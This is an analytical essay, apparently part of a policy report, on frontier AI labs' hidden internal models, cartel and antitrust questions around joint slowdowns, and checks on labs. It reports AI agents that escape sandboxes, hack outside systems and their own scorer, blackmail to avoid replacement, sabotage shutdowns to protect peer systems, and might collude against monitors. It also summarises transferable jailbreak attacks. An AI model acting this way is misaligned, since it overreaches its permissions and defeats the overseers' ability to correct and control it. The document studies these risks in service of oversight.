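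Anthropic responded to OpenAI's openness on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked that labs rarely share such data. The two curves don't show which lab is ahead, because labs test on different text and split it into tokens differently. They are more useful for showing whether each lab is speeding up. OpenAI's chart also includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, which gives the public a rare, if narrow, look at the gap between OpenAI's internal and public models.

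Outsiders have to take the numbers largely on trust, because they have neither the unreleased models nor the code OpenAI used as a test. Labs also have reasons to misrepresent their speed, which is the problem Fearon described. They may want to look fast to attract investors or slow to avoid regulation. OpenAI's admission that publishing helped its competitors makes the figures somewhat more believable, since companies seldom help competitors without a reason.

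### What outsiders can piece together

Leaks, such as those behind Mills's report, are the quickest source, but they are hard to check. If an employee posts that an intelligence explosion has begun, many readers will take it for the usual hype, and convincing them would probably require logs or samples of the model's work. Leaks about harm are easier to confirm because there are victims. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the firms attacked and government testers. California has had a transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, for a year (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*), but state officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below its threshold for mandatory reporting.

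Rivals can see from a lab's hiring which skills it wants, but what new recruits know about a former employer's methods goes out of date quickly when models improve every few weeks. Job cuts are even harder to interpret. A lab that dismisses junior researchers may have automated their work or may be saving money, and it could avoid raising the question by moving them to other teams instead.

Chip purchases and data centres are the hardest things for a lab to hide. Rivals can use them to estimate a rough upper limit on how many experiments the lab can run and how many AI workers it can employ, but not how it divides its computing power between customers and research, or how well it uses that power. Suppose labs A and B each buy 100,000 chips, and lab A discovers a way to do the same training with a third of the computing power. Lab A could then train as though it had 300,000 chips, but satellite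 photographs of the two labs' data centres would look the same.

*Embedded evaluators*, the outside experts Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access, could see much more. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model isn't enough, because a model can do damage while only staff are using it, and much depends on how well the company monitors it. In the Hugging Face case, the trouble arose long before there was a final version to test.

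Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's first agreements, under which a team of six will work inside the company for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could spot it. Apollo Research also secured the right to tell the public about the limits on its work.

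Apollo Research soon reported that OpenAI had limited its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI says it is providing models, training records and monitoring information, but it can remove confidential material from the final report. Transluce, another evaluator, said its own pilot at OpenAI also fell short of employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such schemes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

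Even with full access, these evaluators would be looking for models that disobey their developers, but a balance of power depends on a different question. An executive could use an obedient model to read a ministry's messages and still pass all four parts of the Apollo study. The evaluators are also not responsible for telling the public which lab is ahead, and METR tried to avoid that comparison in its assessment early in 2026.

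The public may learn only part of what evaluators find, even about a single lab. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. METR thinks AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, but the public version of its report omits its reasons for thinking so and most of the evidence it found most informative. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the full version either.

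She therefore worked backwards from the published figure. More computing power accounts for part of a lab's progress, so for total progress to double, better methods must have arrived perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding those methods, AI must have sped up the researchers by the square of that, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out, she estimated a speedup of about ten times, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. Squaring also magnifies any error, and outsiders can't see the evidence that might narrow the range.

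## How several labs can fail outsiders together

Two rival labs can limit each other's power for years without helping a hospital that buys from both. They may both profit from keeping their best models off the market, or agree to slow down on terms that suit them. If their models share a fault, the hospital can't escape it by switching from one to the other.

### What holds a cartel together

*Tacit collusion* is when rivals hold back from competing because each expects the others to do so, without any agreement. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler assumed that a few large sellers would like to keep prices high together, and argued that secret price cuts stop them. A seller who quietly offers one big customer a discount wins that customer while everyone else's prices stay high. The other sellers see only that they have lost some business, and have to guess whether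 someone cheated or they were unlucky. Collusion is therefore easiest when cheating is easy to see. Stigler thought governments were especially easy to collude against, because officials who open sealed bids in public show every bidder who undercut whom.

Later economists turned the idea into a simple condition. Suppose *n* equal firms share a profit of π in every period, so each gets π/n. A cheat takes the whole π for one period, and then competition destroys the profit for good. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value a firm puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. A firm that always holds back gets

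(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/n) ÷ (1 − δ)

while a cheat gets π. Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

**δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

This is 0.5 for two firms and 0.67 for three. Each extra firm makes collusion harder, because it shrinks every firm's share of the profit but not the profit a firm can take by cheating.

If the others need *k* periods to notice, the cheat collects the whole profit *k* times, and the condition becomes

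**δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

| Firms | Noticed after 1 period | After 3 periods | After 6 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

For example, suppose three labs equally share a monthly profit of 90 and have a discount factor of 0.8. Holding back is worth 150 to each lab. Cheating is worth 90 if the others notice after a month, so nobody cheats. If they take three months to notice, cheating is worth about 220, which is more than holding back.

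Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collusion. Firms that could profitably hold back may still compete, particularly if they have no shared idea of what holding back would mean.

### Keeping the best models off the market

Suppose labs A, B and C each have a much stronger model than any they sell, and each is waiting for the others. If lab A puts its best model on sale, its rivals know the same day. They have comparable models, so they can respond as soon as they finish the safeguards and other release work. Lab A would gain a few weeks of extra sales but end an arrangement that was comfortable for it. A small gap between the labs makes this kind of collusion easier because rivals can retaliate quickly.

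Labs have a harder time jointly holding back their public products if they can secretly sell access to better internal models. Lab A could keep its public products modest while letting a bank use its internal model under a confidential contract. This resembles the secret discounts in Stigler's theory of oligopoly, and labs B and C might not notice until the bank stopped buying from them.

Secrecy also hinders safety agreements, for the same reason. If the three labs promise not to let their strongest models run AI research unsupervised, a lab that cheats might hide its advantage for half a year. On the simple model, each lab would then need a monthly discount factor of at least 0.93 for the agreement to hold. An executive who expects whichever lab reaches superintelligence first to win almost everything would have a much lower discount factor, because they don't expect to be sharing the market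 in two years and so give little weight to the profits from sharing it. The prize for cheating would also be far bigger than a few months of profit.

Labs can easily police a shared habit of withholding models, which leaves a hospital with weaker tools. A promise about what happens inside their data centres might protect the hospital from an accident, but labs can hardly police it.

There is little sign that the leading labs colluded to delay releases in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing stronger models. Open-weight developers limit what the leaders could gain by waiting, because they are only months behind and would not be part of any agreement. But if all the leaders did start to hold back, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were colluding, because each lab has its own reasons to wait, such as the cost of a launch or an unsolved safety problem.

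### The calls to slow down together

The labs' leaders have been much more open about wanting to slow research. In a mid-2026 essay, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several labs signed a statement in which they acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. Axios noted the same month that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published strikingly similar proposals for regulation within five weeks.

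In his September essay, Amodei turned this into a plan. He promised embedded evaluators and asked AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He argues that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk.

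Amodei warned that some useful coordination was "legally challenging". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman, Hassabis and Musk responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements for the industry, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

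The companies' request to officials seems to have been broader than Amodei's. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. A waiver for safety conversations would let labs discuss how a model escaped its test environment, but a broad exemption could also cover deals about who releases what and when.

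### The White House accord

President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly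 to set standards and best practices.

Because the controls begin during training, they would apply even to a model that the company never sells, which improves on rules that apply only at release. But the reports go to the company's own board, so a ministry that uses the company's products might never hear about a fault. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop models.

The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves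 other questions unanswered.

Another set of voluntary promises followed in December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

### What antitrust law allows

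Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A promise by several labs to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

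The legal risk depends on how a scheme is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control.

| How labs would pause | Antitrust risk |
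|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | In between, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| All sign a formal agreement with one another | High, because they jointly promise to limit supply |

The features that would make a pause work would also increase the legal risk. Labs would need to notify one another, verify that everyone had stopped and punish anyone who hadn't. In Stigler's terms, these measures help rivals notice cheating sooner, but they would also help prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

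Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a carefully monitored AI pause, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mainly on people who aren't party to any sale. Even so, a lab could face years of litigation before it found out, and triple damages if it lost.

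Encouragement from the White House might not protect labs from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had propped up petrol prices with the knowledge of some federal officials, and the Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. If labs used the accord's regular meetings to agree on release dates, Trump's signature would probably give them little protection. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached certain thresholds, obeying the law would clearly not be a conspiracy.

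On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the executives' public exchange about Amodei's essay was part of an illegal agreement to slow down, and that this agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

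The evidence Huamani describes looks fairly weak. It consists largely of public statements, and Altman's reply endorsed federal requirements rather than a private deal. But labs can see from the case what they risk by going further. An exemption from Congress may also be hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies.

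In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that rivals who behave alike, even knowingly, don't break Section 1 unless they have agreed to do so. The hospital therefore has no antitrust case under that section if every leading lab keeps its best model to itself without agreeing to, while labs that publish a joint plan to make their research safer may have to defend it in court.

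### Safety pact or cartel

The case for cooperation starts with the race between labs. Each lab may keep going because it thinks it is more careful than its rivals, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow.

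The first argument against a joint slowdown is that labs could profit from it. Each could spend less on the race without losing customers, and rules that a big company can afford may ruin a small one. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) calls Amodei's doomsday fears convenient for crushing his competition.

Outsiders have to judge an agreement between labs to slow down by its terms, because the labs' motives won't settle whether it serves the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thinks this makes it feasible, since a lab that slows down alone falls behind. But a cartel's members would also want to keep their commercial advantage, and even a sincere agreement can raise profits.

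The clearest sign of whether an agreement between labs is a cartel or a safety pact is probably what the labs give up. A cartel would limit sales but continue research, because research gives the labs a lasting advantage. A pact against runaway self-improvement would limit research and internal use, and could still allow labs to sell existing models. An agreement only to delay releases may prevent some misuse, but it also widens the gap between the labs and everyone else.

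A promised restraint may also do little to slow AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's experiment with a short waiting period before new models help with AI research would do more if it lasted. Lifland supports such steps but wants a slowdown of many years, with China's cooperation.

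Members of a cartel need to monitor one another, but they have no reason to let customers see what they are doing. If labs want a pause for safety, they should be willing to let an independent body verify it and publish its findings. They should also be able to specify in advance which test results would start and end the pause. They should apply the same thresholds to a newcomer's models as to their own, so that a small company whose models are nowhere near dangerous can carry on.

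Amodei's legislative proposals meet these standards fairly well. They would restrict the use of new models in research, and he wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as arguing that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from being sued for harm. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would more likely have asked for the opposite. The accord doesn't look much like a cartel agreement either, since none of its four layers restricts supply. The broad exemption is more worrying because it would remove a legal barrier before anyone had settled what the labs would do without it.

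### The Hugging Face incident and its relatives

Even if the labs never coordinate, their models can go wrong in similar ways. In the most serious known case in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. In Amodei's account, some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was scoring its work.

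The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that a swarm with similar motives and greater skill could be catastrophic. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a guess by an executive who was arguing for a slowdown. He has good grounds for expecting models' hacking skills to grow quickly, but whether his forecast comes true also depends on how well defenders do in the meantime.

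The incident was partly a failure of management. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a *sandbox*, a sealed-off test environment, and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

Other labs had milder accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. Amodei wants every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

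A hospital that left OpenAI for Anthropic after the incident would have moved to another company with the same kind of problem. The labs may have made similar mistakes in building their test environments, so the accidents don't prove that the models share a fault. Such mistakes would be easier to fix than a fault in the models, but in either case several labs' models could break into the same outsider's system.

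### Why rival models fail alike

The leading labs train their models on much the same public text, using similar methods, and hire one another's researchers. This helps keep the labs evenly matched, but it also gives their models similar weaknesses. For example, if training rewards high scores, models from several labs may learn to cheat on the scoring.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both had picked a wrong answer at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also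 found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, and that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

A second lab offers less protection when its model tends to miss the same flaws as the first lab's. Suppose lab A's model misses 20% of the flaws in a hospital's software, and so does lab B's. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4% of the flaws. If lab B's model misses half of whatever lab A's model misses, both miss 10%. The hospital still benefits from paying both labs, but much less than it might think.

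Models from different labs can share bad behaviour as well as mistakes. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the rates show little about how models behave in ordinary use. They do suggest that a problem found in one lab's model is likely to exist in its rivals' models too.

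The similarity between labs' models has limits. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes how researchers used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models obey harmful requests. When they tried the strings on commercial models, the strings worked on GPT-4 about half the time but on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. One of the open-weight models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why OpenAI's models were so vulnerable. If so, this kind of training, called distillation, spreads weaknesses along with skills, and a hospital that wants an independent check should ask where the second model's training data came from.

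### Could rival systems work together?

A more extreme possibility is that misaligned systems from different labs deliberately help one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that twenty superintelligent systems with different goals would rather strike a bargain than waste resources fighting over the future. He thinks people would be left out because they couldn't understand the systems' code well enough to know which promises to trust. One lab's system would then not protect people from another's.

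Game theory provides some support for the idea that rival labs' systems could cooperate with each other. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single encounter where each would normally gain by cheating. A program can cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own and refuse otherwise. People can't prove their intentions this way. But systems from rival labs would have different code, and neither would ordinarily be able to read the other's. Even if they could, nobody knows how to read a model's intentions from the billions of numbers that make up today's models.

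The experimental evidence is suggestive but indirect, and none of the cases below involves two labs' systems jointly planning to escape control. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let language models set prices for competing firms. The models soon charged more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from American and Chinese developers in invented workplaces where another AI system faced shutdown. Without being told to, some interfered with the shutdown or gave deliberately wrong answers to protect the other system. The agents in the Hugging Face swarm cooperated in much more elaborate ways outside an experiment, but they all belonged to OpenAI and were working on the same task.

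Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people can make it very hard for AI systems to collude. They can use many different systems, give each a narrow job and limited information, and reward those that expose the others. A conspiracy fails if one member reports it, so each additional system makes it more fragile. Stigler's problem also applies, because every conspirator has to worry that the others will secretly cheat. A system that is slightly behind also has reason to fear that the leader will break the bargain after winning.

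Drexler's argument is convincing for systems that people can still test and replace. It is weaker if a handful of labs train very similar systems and give them broad access and long memories, which is roughly where commercial AI agents are heading. A ministry that relies on lab B's model to monitor lab A's can at least test how both models behave now. Its staff could instruct a copy of lab A's model to steal files and count how often lab B's model reports the theft. They could then repeat the test with an unrelated model of similar skill in place of lab A's. If lab B's model reports the unrelated model more often, the ministry needs a different model to monitor lab A's.

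## What governments and the public can still do

A ministry that catches lab A stealing its files can call the police, sue, or stop buying from lab A, even if lab A has the better model. Governments and the public had ways to restrain companies long before AI, and most of these still work on a company whose models they can't match. But some depend on knowing what the company is doing, and those get weaker as the public gap grows.

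### Law and armed force

A court can order lab A to stop training a model, fine it if it continues, and eventually send its executives to prison. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) lists blunt measures US politicians might take if the pace of AI frightened them: shutting down one or two labs, banning the deployment of new models, making labs use all their computing power to serve customers, or telling chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal.

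Leicht has a low opinion of such measures, but they take little expertise to enforce. An inspector with no AI at all can tell whether a data centre is running. A ban on training models that deceive their developers is much harder to enforce, because the inspector has to understand a model that may be better at deception than any tool is at detecting it. A large gap between internal and public models therefore weakens careful rules much more than crude ones. Leicht also points out that a bill can take longer to pass than a lab takes to produce a new generation of models.

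Victims can also sue after something goes wrong. Mowshowitz calls liability a vital tool but says it isn't enough alone, because the incentives are misaligned. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that causes damage worth ten times the company's total value costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Victims also have to prove what the model did, and the best evidence is on the lab's computers.

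Court orders ultimately rely on police and soldiers. A data centre is a large building that can't move, and a few engineers with an armed escort could cut off its electricity. A lab's lead over the public doesn't change this until its models can hack the army's systems or talk its officers out of acting. Only the home state can use force in this way, because a foreign government that attacked a data centre in Texas, for example, would be starting a war.

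### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government used several of these powers against a leading lab in 2026. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute to failed talks over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

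On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026) reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended both measures a month later. She wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that the measures would cripple Anthropic, and that the government seemed to be punishing the company for criticizing it in the press. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her saying that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

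In August, Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. But the Pentagon had also relied on a separate legal basis for its designation of Anthropic, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on that basis by two votes to one. The ruling supported restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

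A government can evidently threaten a lab's survival without having a comparable model, so the public gap barely weakened the Pentagon's position. But the Pentagon used its power as a customer, which gave it no control over Anthropic's internal models. The company kept training new ones, and in November it had its record stock market debut.

The dispute also shows that governments and the public can want different things from a lab. People who feared autonomous weapons or mass surveillance had reason to side with Anthropic. Davidson and colleagues recommend that labs write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts, but this protection would be lost if a government could ruin any lab that insisted on such terms. In this case, the courts protected outsiders partly by restraining the government.

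An ordinary boycott is simpler, and any customer can join one. It works best on a lab that needs the revenue and has close competitors. A large gap between the lab's internal and public models weakens a boycott, because a lab that values its internal model mainly for research loses little when a hospital stops buying the weaker public one.

### Chips, electricity and land

Labs need an enormous number of chips and depend on a few companies to make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. A government with authority over any of these companies could cut off a lab's supply, however good the lab's models were.

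This works slowly, because the lab keeps the chips it already has. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so the share held by a lab that got no new chips would fall to half after seven months and a quarter after fourteen. That would be a severe penalty in an ordinary business, but it may come too late if the lab's research is already accelerating. A government could instead limit how much computing power labs spend on research. Leicht says such limits are popular because they are easy to measure, but he thinks labs could game them fairly easily, for example by recording a research project as work for a customer.

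Local voters have had more success than most national politicians. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

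These voters didn't need to know anything about internal models, so a large public gap doesn't make this kind of vote less effective. But a vote can't stop a data centre that is already running, and a company that loses in one town can try another. A company could also answer the complaints by paying for its own power plant, which wouldn't restrain its research.

Scarce computing power could even widen the gap between the models labs use internally and those the public can use. A lab that can't build another data centre has to choose between serving customers and doing its own research, and Anthropic reportedly already uses most of its computing power internally. If a lab puts research first, a town's vote to block a data centre mainly slows the service that the public gets.

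National governments can also weaken local opposition. Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, criticized a bill then before the Senate that would reform power-line planning but sharply limit courts' ability to review unlawful environmental decisions. Residents who sued over a project's permits to delay it would be less likely to succeed.

### Shareholders and voters

Investors can restrain a company by voting out its directors, selling their shares or refusing to lend it money. Anthropic's public shareholders mostly cannot vote out its directors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that a trust, whose trustees cannot directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything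 else, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Shareholders can't replace the founders under this arrangement. That could help outsiders if the founders wanted to stop research for a year and shareholders objected, but it could hurt them if shareholders thought the company was being reckless. The trust could act as a check because it can change the board, but outsiders don't choose the trustees.

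Shareholders can still influence Anthropic through its share price and its need for money. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model and limit how soon new models could help with research. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution. Shareholders have less influence when a lab's internal models are far ahead of its public ones, because they have to judge the lab by its products and whatever else it discloses.

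National elections can lead to laws with much wider effects than a local ban. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported after the November elections that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. But US congressional elections are two years apart. At the pace of Anthropic's three releases in five months, a lab would release about fourteen models between elections. Voters would also be reacting to the models they had seen, which might be much weaker than those inside the labs.

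### Staff who refuse or speak out

Employees are the only people outside a lab's leadership who routinely use its internal models. Some of the insiders who told Mills about the gap wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

People disagree about whether worried employees should leave. Under a proposal called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), employees who think their company is recklessly building dangerous technology would quit at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, opposes it. He wants to keep open an option he calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use their lead to make a powerful model safer, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

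Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), stressing that he had only medium confidence in his views. He considers plan C functionally the same as openly trying to dominate everyone else, because in both, people who think they are the good guys race to build powerful AI first. Plan C also depends on making both gaps large, with rivals well behind and the public kept waiting until the last possible moment. Outsiders would then have to trust a company that had deliberately kept them from checking it. On the other hand, if only the most worried employees resign, the company loses the people most likely to object from inside.

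A large public gap makes employees' testimony more valuable, because outsiders have fewer other ways to find out what a lab can do. Employees can also refuse to work, which gives them power while a lab needs its researchers. That power weakens once AI systems can do the same work, and the leaders of a fully automated lab could carry on without most of their staff.

### Are governments a generation behind?

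Some government bodies can test models that the public can't use. AISI did this with Mythos Preview, and it tested OpenAI's two Astra models without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST announced agreements that gave what is now its Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission the legal power to demand access to general-purpose models in order to evaluate them. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has less power over a model that a lab never sells. Most other states probably have neither such a power nor an agreement for access. China's government has authority over DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but no lawful way to inspect an American lab.

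Testing a model for a few weeks is also much less useful than being able to keep using it. AISI can warn a hospital that a new model can break into networks like its own, but the hospital's staff still have to fix the flaws with weaker tools. Programmes such as Project Glasswing help the defenders that a lab selects. The rest of government, including most ministries and police forces, uses roughly what other customers can buy.

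In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton used a METR chart to make a rough estimate of how far Anthropic's best public model lagged behind its best internal one each day from late February to late September 2026. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. The average gap was about 5 points on a capability index called AECI. If that index has a similar scale to Epoch AI's, this is a little over half the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

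"A generation behind" is a fair description of a government that buys Anthropic's public models, though it sometimes overstates the gap. The gap varied a lot, peaking in the months before Fable 5 went on sale and then shrinking. AISI's testers are less far behind, since they may see a model before customers do. A state that relies on open-weight models or can lose access at any moment is worse off than the phrase suggests.

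Governments can also widen the gap. When the US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, customers went back to an older model. Brinton's average rises to 5.4 points when he includes that period. The order showed that a government can take a lab's best product off the market within days of launch, but it restricted access to the model, not Anthropic's research.

### Could a lab outgrow the state?

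A government can use these powers only while it is stronger than the lab. Cotra fears that a rapid feedback loop could leave only one company with models good enough to protect the country from other AI, and the government could then lose its advantage. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that if those models obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the ordinary chain of command, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents. A company that kept its models to itself might also build its own weapons.

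Davidson and colleagues explain that even dictators have historically needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could replace all of them, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing.

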